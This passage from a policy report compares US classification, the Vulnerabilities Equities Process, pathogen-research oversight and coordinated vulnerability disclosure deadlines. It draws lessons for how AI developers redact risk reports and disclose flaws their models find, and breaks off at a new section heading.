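Critics argue that agencies classify far too much despite the order. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, an article from September 2026, blames a lack of objective standards. The article notes that it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a document for release and for the CIA to insist that it stay secret. Both apply the same order, but its central phrase, "damage to the national security", has no strict definition. In 1997, a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that a culture of secrecy was so entrenched that Congress should write the rules into law, but Congress largely ignored the recommendation.

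Officials have made similar admissions. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a Defense Department official responsible for security policy, estimated that about half of classified information was overclassified. This was an informed guess, and no agency has measured the figure. The National Security Archive gives the example of a 1964 memo by McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, on the emergency use of nuclear weapons. Defence agencies refused to release its substance, but the appeals panel released it in full in 1998.

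Nobody can say how large the problem is, partly because agencies' data were so poor that ISOO stopped publishing government-wide totals after those for 2017. That year agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 reuses of classified information for each new secret. ISOO's inspections give only a partial picture. In fiscal year 2024 inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they reviewed, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't show that the document should have been public. More worryingly, they found that one agency had a fully compliant guide that none of the employees they interviewed used or knew about.

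ISOO's director warned the president in the same report that overclassification and poor access to information erode public trust and put national security at risk. If officials classify trivial information, their colleagues may take the markings on important information less seriously.

A strict rule can also lead officials to use a different label. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed a law that would let the defence secretary exempt "controlled unclassified information" from public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). Agencies use that category for sensitive information that doesn't qualify for classification. The proposal would let officials keep such records secret without meeting the order's harm test.

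Defenders of classification reply that wrongly releasing a document is worse than wrongly withholding it, because an agency can release a withheld document later but cannot take back a released one. When Trump said in July 2026 that one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official warned that careless releases could expose cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships or get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). Harmless-looking details can also become dangerous when an adversary combines them.

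The defenders also have a point about the statistics. Many derivative decisions are trivial. When one agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, ISOO found that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies. The panel's high release rate comes from an unusual sample of mostly old papers.

These replies justify caution about recent and specific information, but not making a researcher wait ten years for someone to read a file from 1961. That delay hurts the public rather than the official, who may lose a career by releasing something harmful. The order allows agencies to punish officials who knowingly or negligently classify too much, but the Knight First Amendment Institute still sees a need for new financial penalties for leaders of agencies that do so habitually, and for cash awards to employees who successfully challenge classifications. In the condition for keeping a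 rule, pL ≥ g, the panel raises the chance of exposure, p, but the loss, L, is close to zero if the official retired before the panel ruled.

### What an AI developer could copy

Developers already have some version of a harm test, in their own policies or in California's SB 53. The order is stricter in that it requires damage to the nation, whereas developers can also redact to protect their own intellectual property. The order also bans classifying information to restrain competition, so an official may not classify a document to keep a supplier ahead of its rivals. Companies can't reasonably adopt that ban because they have to compete, but they could keep commercial and safety redactions separate and require a stronger case for the commercial ones when a passage bears on catastrophic risk.

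AI companies could adopt the bans on the other motives almost at once. The published redaction rules of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do not explicitly ban redacting a passage to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. Dario Amodei's proposal that developers should not remove evaluators' findings merely because they are unfavourable comes close, but it covers outside evaluators' work rather than a company's own reports. A ban wouldn't stop a determined executive, but it would let the 200 or more Anthropic employees who can read the full risk report point to a specific breach. At present they would have to argue that the company had struck the wrong balance.

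SB 53 and the Frontier Model Forum's guidance also do not require developers to publish redacted material after a set time. Some AI secrets will stay dangerous for decades, as some weapon designs do, and the order's long exemptions allow for this. But a description of a security control may no longer need to be secret once the company has replaced that control. A review date beside each redaction would at least make the company reconsider whether to keep withholding the material.

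Classified documents also carry a block of text that identifies who classified them, or the source of the classification, and when the classification should end. A developer could likewise name a responsible officer and a review date for each redaction without revealing anything about the hidden passage.

The largest gap is that readers have no right of appeal. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of some heavily redacted reports, but a reader can't start one or choose which passage the reviewer should examine. A right to challenge particular redactions would make use of outsiders' knowledge, much as historians use theirs to pick promising cases for the appeals panel. The workload should be manageable, because a developer publishes a few risk reports a year while the US government produces millions of classified documents.

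Speed would matter more in appeals over AI secrecy than it does for historians. The appeal over the Laos papers took about ten years, and the National Security Archive spent twelve years getting a report in which a presidential advisory board concluded that the danger of nuclear war with the Soviet Union had been real during the 1983 war scare. Both releases still helped people understand the past. A ruling on an AI risk report would have to arrive while the company was still using the model. The American system shows that a deadline won't achieve this if nothing happens when the institution misses it.

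## What happened when governments published criteria for software flaws and dangerous biology?

In November 2017 the White House published the rules by which US agencies decide whether to report a newly found software flaw to its maker or keep it for hacking. A month later the Department of Health and Human Services published its criteria for funding experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Both deal with technical knowledge that, like many dangerous-capability results, helps both attackers and defenders. Neither gives outsiders the right of appeal they have over classified documents, so the public depends on what the agencies choose to report.

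### How the government decides to keep a software flaw

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An intelligence agency that finds one can use it to break into an adversary's computers, but criminals or foreign spies who find the same flaw can break into American computers. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests.

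Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts that the government created its process for reviewing software flaws in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in a widely used encryption library. Intelligence officials denied it and supported their denial by revealing that they had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing" such flaws. They didn't mention that agencies had largely ignored the process until 2013. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, later told Zero Day that in those years only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only internally.

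The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the 2010 policy through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In the copy from the U.S. government (2015), the paragraph telling agencies to classify flaws under their own guidance carries a "secret" marking. Pressure for a fuller account grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA hacking tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The White House published a new charter on 15 November 2017, which sets out these steps:

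1. An agency that finds a new flaw submits a description of it, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The NSA acts as secretariat.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree with the recommendation.
3. If they disagree, they discuss the case, and the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
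4. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw normally tells the maker within seven business days.
5. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until it discloses the flaw or the flaw becomes public or harmless. The board reconsiders sooner if an agency learns that somebody else is exploiting the flaw.
6. The secretariat writes an annual report, with at least an executive summary that is unclassified.

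The board has members from ten bodies: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the White House budget office, the CIA and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. The board may also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

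The charter lists four groups of considerations. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and whether users would install a fix. The other three are the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations; the effect on relations with industry; and the effect on relations with other countries. Agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

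The charter sets out a balancing test with a stated default but gives the considerations no weights, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions on the same flaw. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for estimating the risk. Even Microsoft struggles to estimate how many medical devices or banking machines contain a particular piece of its code.

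### Flaws that skip the review

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter says that sensitive operations and agreements with partners may restrict what the government can disclose. The annex that defines these exceptions is classified, so the public knows the general rule but only roughly what it exempts.

According to Zero Day, the 2010 policy exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are, but the board doesn't decide whether to disclose them. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to break into the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

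An agency partly controls this exemption because it can agree to a seller's terms or look elsewhere, just as Anthropic partly controls its legal ground for redaction. The exemption also applies where disclosure may matter most. Zero Day explains that a seller would require a non-disclosure agreement if it wanted to sell the same flaw to other customers. When a flaw has more buyers, more people can attack with it, so the case for getting it fixed is stronger.

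### The report that did not appear

The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, welcomed the new information in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), issued the same day as the charter. Thompson, who wrote that statement, was less pleased three years later, reporting in *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* (2021) that the public had seen none of the promised unclassified summaries. The Trump administration had also abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator, the official the charter put in charge of the process.

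Thompson could identify this failure because the charter had promised something anyone could look for. She could not tell whether agencies were following the rest of the charter or whether the administration had quietly changed it. She also thought the charter had weakened the campaign for a law because it "somewhat placated" the people who had pushed hardest for reform. Two bills introduced in 2017 to write parts of the process into law had not passed.

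The U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the congressional intelligence committees a classified report each year. The report must state how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they disclosed, and how many they excluded, by category. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws were disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. Congress passed these requirements in December 2019, and in March 2022 it also required the director to publish the appendix.

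The first published count covers fiscal year 2023, and Senator Ron Wyden released it in early 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that agencies disclosed 39 flaws that year, 29 of them newly submitted and ten reconsidered from earlier years. The number patched was unknown because the intelligence agencies didn't collect that information, and they still had no means of producing the figure more than three years after Congress had asked for it. Zero Day noted that the government should also have published appendices going back to 2018, but only this one was available.

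The ten reconsidered flaws are the most informative part of the count because they show that the board sometimes reverses a decision to keep a flaw. The appendix does not reveal how long the government had held them or why the board changed its mind. If the reason was that somebody else had started exploiting them, publishing it would have told the public something about how often other people find the flaws that the government is keeping.

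The number of disclosures isn't enough to tell whether agencies usually disclose the flaws they review. In earlier years, officials claimed that the government disclosed more than 90% of them. The government withheld about three flaws if the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new submissions, and 58 if they were a third. Both figures are consistent with everything the government has published, and neither includes flaws that skipped the review or were left over from earlier years.

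### The process in 2026

The reporting requirement is still the only part of the process required by law. Under the U.S. Code, intelligence agencies must tell the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit, but they don't have to tell the public. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and former government cybersecurity strategist, warned in Zero Day's article that the Trump administration could reverse the default, so that agencies keep flaws secret unless they have a reason to disclose them.

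AI has since put a different kind of strain on the process. *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argued in September that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI is finding so many. The argument carries some weight because Daniel was the official who first described the process in public. The security company Rapid7 also called for updates to the process in a paper it presented to the White House in June, which it describes in *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026). Submissions to the main public catalogue of software flaws had already grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, before AI tools sped up the search.

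A board whose members get five business days to consider each flaw may not be able to handle many more flaws. AI also weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, because when many people can easily search the same code, somebody else is more likely to find what the NSA has found. A yearly review may then be too infrequent.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a new channel for reporting flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies. The order, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), gives a role in this work to the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA. Companies that report flaws will want to know whether the NSA could keep one for its own use. A public answer would probably reassure them more than another general statement in favour of disclosure.

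### The bird flu papers

The US government's rules for pathogen research grew out of a dispute over redaction. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects.

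In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise the government, and it reviewed the results after the scientists already had them. Supporters of redaction feared that a terrorist or a careless laboratory would copy the work. Opponents replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds, and that other scientists couldn't check a result without its methods.

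The compromise was to send the missing details only to people who needed them. Nobody had a workable way to decide who those people were, or to stop the details from spreading once hundreds of laboratories and health ministries had them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that publishing the papers in full, after a delay, was better than publishing them in part. The Frontier Model Forum's tier for trusted networks depends on what was missing in 2012, a workable way to choose who receives the details and keep them from spreading further.

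The advisory board met again in March, read revised versions of both papers and heard a classified briefing. It then voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. In a letter that leaked to the press, board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The public could read the vote and the board's explanation but not the briefing, so it could not judge how much the classified evidence had influenced the vote.

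### Published criteria, unnamed reviewers

The government published its first general policy on such research during that March meeting. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous agents. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", known as P3CO.

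Under the framework, a potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as "enhanced" if somebody had made it more transmissible or more virulent. The funding agency, usually NIH, first decided whether a proposed project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. If so, it referred the project to a committee of department officials. The committee made a recommendation, and the agency decided whether to fund the work.

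The committee applied eight published criteria:

- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
- The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and securely.
- They are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
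- The type of funding allows continuing oversight.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

These criteria are more specific than the flaw-review considerations, because a project has to satisfy all eight. A critic can show that a project fails the criteria by finding a safer method that works as well. But the third criterion is a balancing test, and the committee did not publish how it weighed the two sides.

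The framework also exempted work to monitor natural outbreaks or develop vaccines, which did not count as creating an enhanced pathogen even if it used similar techniques. In 2023 the biosecurity advisory board recommended ending these blanket exemptions. The board could say exactly what it wanted to remove because the exemptions were public, unlike those for software flaws.

In 2018 the committee approved two flu projects, one at each of the laboratories behind the 2011 papers. The public learned of the approvals in February 2019, when *Science* reported them. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins, protested in the *Washington Post* that the government had neither announced nor explained its decisions. They wanted to see the committee's assessment of risks and benefits and to know who had made it.

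The department told *Science* that it couldn't release the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details of grant competitions. This was a weak reason for withholding them entirely, because officials could have removed a scientist's unpublished ideas and still explained why they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. It was an even weaker reason not to name the reviewers, since NIH names the members of its ordinary grant review panels. The risk of harassment is a better argument for keeping reviewers of controversial experiments anonymous, but the department could still have described their expertise.

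By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. This may mean that few scientists proposed such work, or that NIH referred too little of it. That January the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the department had not set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. It recommended that the department write one and tell researchers, Congress and the public about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria.

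### Replacing the framework

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy to replace the framework. Scientists and their institutions, who know the experiment best but also have the most to lose from a delay, would first assess whether a project needed extra oversight. Projects involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential would still go to a federal department for review.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for a public source of information on research covered by the new policy, including projects the government had stopped, where the law allowed. This would let outsiders see how officials applied the rule. The 2017 framework never required such disclosure.

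The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. By then NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, according to *Science*. Like Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2011, scientists faced decisions about their work before they had detailed criteria. This time the decisions were based on a broad definition in an executive order.

### What outsiders could do with the criteria

The table compares the two systems on the five things that an institution can disclose about a secret.

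| What the public could learn | Software flaws | Pathogen research, 2017 framework |
|---|---|---|
| That something is secret | That the government keeps some flaws, but not how many or in which products | That the committee reviews some projects, though the press revealed the first approvals |
| The rule | The charter, except for the classified annex on exceptions | The definition, the exceptions and all eight criteria |
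| How officials applied it | 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023 | The results of a few reviews, but little on projects that NIH did not refer |
| The reasons in a case | None | None from the committee |
| Who checked | The agencies on the board, but not their votes | Federal officials, whose names the department withheld |

The two systems look similar on paper, but critics of pathogen research could make much more specific complaints. Scientists usually publish their work, and NIH lists the grants it funds in a public database, so anyone could compare a project with the framework's definition.

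Members of Congress asked why NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that paid for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, had not gone to the committee. In October 2021 NIH replied that its staff had examined the research plan and found that it didn't meet the definition, because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people. Critics called this reading far too narrow. The argument forced NIH to defend its interpretation of a specific sentence, though it did not settle whether NIH was right. The GAO later found that part of that sentence had no agreed meaning.

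A second inquiry still depended heavily on the agency's answers. In 2022 a scientist at NIH told *Science* about plans to move genes from a deadlier type of mpox virus into the type then spreading around the world. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked how NIH had reviewed the work, which they would probably not have known to do without that remark. They reported in 2024 that it had taken them about a year and a half to learn that NIH had approved such an experiment in 2015. NIH maintained that the scientists never carried it out.

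Critics of the flaw-review process rarely have a case to point to, because a software maker usually doesn't know that a flaw exists and so can't complain that the government is keeping it secret. Thompson describes one exception, a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser that FBI investigators exploited but never reported to Mozilla. Under the charter, the agencies should have reviewed a flaw like that, but Mozilla had no way to find out whether they did.

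The charter did help people ask better questions about the process as a whole. An aide to Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public doesn't know how many decisions are unanimous, how often agencies that hack outvote agencies that defend, or how many decisions follow an appeal. The aide could ask for those figures because the government had revealed that the agencies vote and can appeal. The government could publish all three figures without identifying any flaw.

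Outsiders know least about the first decision, whether a case needs review at all. An agency can exempt a flaw from review by buying it under a non-disclosure agreement, and NIH could keep a project from the committee by deciding that it didn't meet the definition. AI developers make a similar decision when they judge whether a model or a redacted report meets the threshold for outside review. They could publish how many cases they considered and how many they sent to a reviewer. A count of completed reviews alone, like the figure of 39 flaws, wouldn't let readers tell a cautious institution from one that rarely applies its own rule.

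## What does a disclosure deadline add to a rule?

A US agency can keep a software flaw secret for years, subject to reviews that the public never sees. Many researchers outside government instead follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker about a flaw first and the public later, usually by a deadline. Outsiders who know the deadline can check whether the flaw was disclosed on time, even if they know nothing else about it.

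### From private report to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the maker. The maker writes a fix, called a patch, and sends it to users. The researcher then publishes the technical details, which help other people test the patch and look for similar flaws.

Software makers don't always reply to reports of flaws. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates between researchers and companies, explains how it handles this in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. It plans to publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, or on another date it negotiates with the researcher. If the maker stays silent, CERT/CC warns other companies whose products contain the flawed code, sends the maker a reminder and publishes anyway.

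Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had spent more than a decade letting makers choose the disclosure date, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Many fixes took over six months, and makers never fixed some flaws. The team then introduced deadlines, after which it would publish a flaw even if nobody had fixed it. After that change, one maker responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero chose these examples itself, and the makers may have had other reasons to improve.

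The team also argues that publishing an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers much. An attack usually requires several flaws, and Project Zero typically publishes only one of them. Anyone skilled enough to find the others could probably have carried out the attack without the published one.

### How often do makers meet the deadline?

From 2021 until November 2026, Google's Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then gave users 30 days to install the patch. If a vendor released a patch on day 47, for example, the team published the flaw's details on day 77, as its *90+30 policy* explains. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published the details that day, unless the vendor promised a patch within the next 14 days.

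By July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a patch. It counted the other 95.5% as fixed within the deadline, but that figure includes flaws patched during the 14-day extension. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the team introduced extensions in 2015, makers fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within 90 days.

A more recent list, in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, shows a similar result. By 3 November 2026, makers had fixed or otherwise closed 57 of the flaws on that year's list, 54 of them within 90 days. Another six were overdue, so 54 of 63, or 86%, met the deadline. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of the five were 141 days late. Anyone reading the list could see that Google was missing a deadline set by its own researchers.

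### Why a deadline is easier to check

Readers can check a deadline with a calendar only if they know the date of the report. Before 2025, Project Zero didn't announce a flaw until it published the details, so outsiders would not have noticed if it had quietly dropped one. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week, naming the maker and the product and giving the dates of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). This turns a deep secret into a shallow one, because outsiders now know that Project Zero is withholding something, though not the details. Attackers learn little from the notice, because all complex software has flaws.

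In November 2026 Project Zero also removed most of the judgement from its rule. It now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw, a policy *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls "Full 90". The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team is shortening it gradually because makers warned that some of them couldn't yet work that fast and might stop trying.

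AI was the main reason for the change. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with makers over whether each one is fixed. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days of secrecy no longer protected users.

Project Zero doesn't adjust the deadline for severity either. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. The drawback of a fixed period is that some flaws take longer to fix. Project Zero gave makers 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and says it will still make rare exceptions. By July 2025 it had extended the deadline for ten flaws, on five occasions.

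CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the centre more discretion over its 45-day deadline. It bases the final schedule on "the best interests of the community overall" and allows the centre not to publish a flaw at all. An outsider who knows when the 45 days began can tell when they have passed, but can't tell whether CERT/CC had a good reason to wait longer.

### Flaws that AI models find

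Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, mostly open-source projects. In November 2026 it shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with those it reports in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic normally publishes full technical details 30 days after a patch.

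| Who reports the flaw | Deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Flaws that attackers are already using; details that are already public; a maker's request to publish; rare special cases |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Especially serious or trivial threats; flaws that require changes to a standard; dates negotiated with the maker |
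| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Seven days if attackers are using the flaw; 14-day extensions; other "compelling" security reasons |

Anthropic has already missed its old 90-day deadline. The company publishes a list of its findings, each with a date and a hash commitment (a fingerprint of the hidden text). Without needing to know what any of the flaws were, the security company VulnCheck used the list to count ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication and predicted that another 168 would reach the deadline within a month.

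In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished after more than 90 days. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days and promised to publish the details afterwards, under the policy that starts on 1 January. Anthropic could argue that it hadn't broken a promise, because it had said only that it "aimed" to publish within 90 days. But it had to explain the delay and set a new date, and readers can check whether it meets that one too.

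The deadline doesn't cover flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet reported. By 2 November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of its findings, but the company had passed only 1,862 of these on to maintainers. Anthropic blames limited capacity. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or flaws that nobody needed to fix, but the disclosure period hadn't begun for the rest.

Maintainers have limited capacity too. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in total, including some that no outside firm had checked, and knew of patches for only 629, or 12%. Many reports were recent, so this isn't comparable with Project Zero's 95.5%. But it suggests that with shorter deadlines, more flaws will be published before they're fixed, unless maintainers get help. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can.

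### Two attacks on cryptography, and a third that stayed secret

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was meant to withstand future quantum computers. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that, for the smallest test version, the weakness reduced the number of operations needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic disclosed both the effect of the weakness and its kind, a hidden symmetry in the mathematics.

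Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew their proposal the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the announcement put no users at risk and there was nothing to patch.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a widely used method for encrypting and signing data. Its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to forge signatures and to factor keys, which reveals their secret part. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2048 bits and longer remained secure. A forgery still took four billion queries, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). Here users did need protection, but they could already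 get it by switching to longer keys.

Companies face a harder choice when people still depend on the system and can't replace it quickly. In late November, a group of 21 cryptography experts listed a statement on its website but had not yet published it. According to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026), rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining such claims.

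On 2 December, three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no immediate and widespread threat (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. By then the conflicting warnings had rattled markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

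OpenAI and Anthropic then said that some of their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies will not publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. They may well be right to keep the methods secret while so many systems still need replacing. But the public first heard of a possible discovery through rumours about 2048-bit RSA rather than an official notice. Project Zero's notices list the product and a date, which leaves less room for speculation.

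### Do the norms of computer security suit AI?

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, it called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used the comparison with computer security against OpenAI. One of two students who rebuilt the model pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that the comparison might not hold.

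One question is whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered it anyway or can't use it, while defenders gain a lot if a good remedy exists and is easy to distribute. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more, because attackers can often find the flaw independently, and the software's maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically.

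Disclosed problems are harder to fix in some other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Nuclear research is a worse case, because publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would often resemble these harder cases, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone, and no company can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software might detect fake voices, but attackers can train their models to evade a detector, and screening everyone's calls would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security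 on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

One argument against withholding is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. The paper rejects this as an excuse and suggests that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to decide. Another argument is that hostile states could make the discovery themselves. The paper replies that many less capable attackers could not.

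Their argument has held up fairly well, though they wrote it before AI models could find thousands of software flaws. Software makers can patch each flaw, so the usual norms still work for the flaws themselves, but patching doesn't remove the model's ability to find more. They also considered only the effect on security, and acknowledged that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories accountable. Their argument is therefore a good reason to withhold the details of a dangerous result, but a weaker reason to hide that the result exists.

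### Why a strict deadline fails for some results

A deadline for publishing a flaw works partly as a threat. Project Zero's threat is believable because the team has carried it out 95 times and each publication does limited harm. The threat is also usually aimed at another company, whereas a developer that tests its own model would be threatening itself.

Suppose such a developer finds that its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and promises to publish the full result in 90 days whether or not there is a defence. The defence might be a new vaccine, or screening by every company that sells DNA, and either could take years. If there were still no defence on day 90, the developer would do more harm by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Everyone could foresee this, so few would believe the promise. The same problem faces the government that promises never to build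 levees on a flood plain.

Whether a fix is possible also depends on how the developer released the model. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can block a particular misuse for every user at once, which is fairly close to a patch. It could then publish the details later. It can't block misuse of weights that people have already downloaded, so waiting for a fix before publishing could mean never publishing.

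### What could carry over

A developer could set a deadline for each result it withholds. By then, it would have to publish the result or announce that it was extending the secrecy, until what date, and why. Readers couldn't judge whether an extension was justified, but they would notice if the developer missed the deadline, and they could count the extensions.

Secrecy could expire automatically for results that become harmless, such as a weakness in a model's safeguards that the developer has fixed everywhere the model runs. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance leaves sharing such results optional, but a developer could promise to share them. Secrecy about instructions for making a weapon should not expire automatically.

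Early notice is probably the part of Project Zero's practice most useful for AI. If a developer announced only the results it was withholding, each notice would warn the public, but attackers would also learn which model to try, and rivals would learn how far ahead the developer was. The developer could avoid most of this harm by announcing every planned test of a certain kind before running it, with the subject, the date and a code name for the model, so that the notice would reveal nothing about the result. Readers would also learn of tests that the developer never reported on.

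The deadline would have to run from the announced date of the test. If it runs only from a further step by the company, results can go without a deadline until the company takes that step, as with Anthropic's thousands of confirmed but unreported flaws.

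## Do developers decide by their published rules, and keep them?

AI developers rarely attach dates to their promises, so outsiders usually have to compare what a company did with what its policy seemed to require. The hardest test so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public because of a danger that its main safety policy didn't cover.

### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

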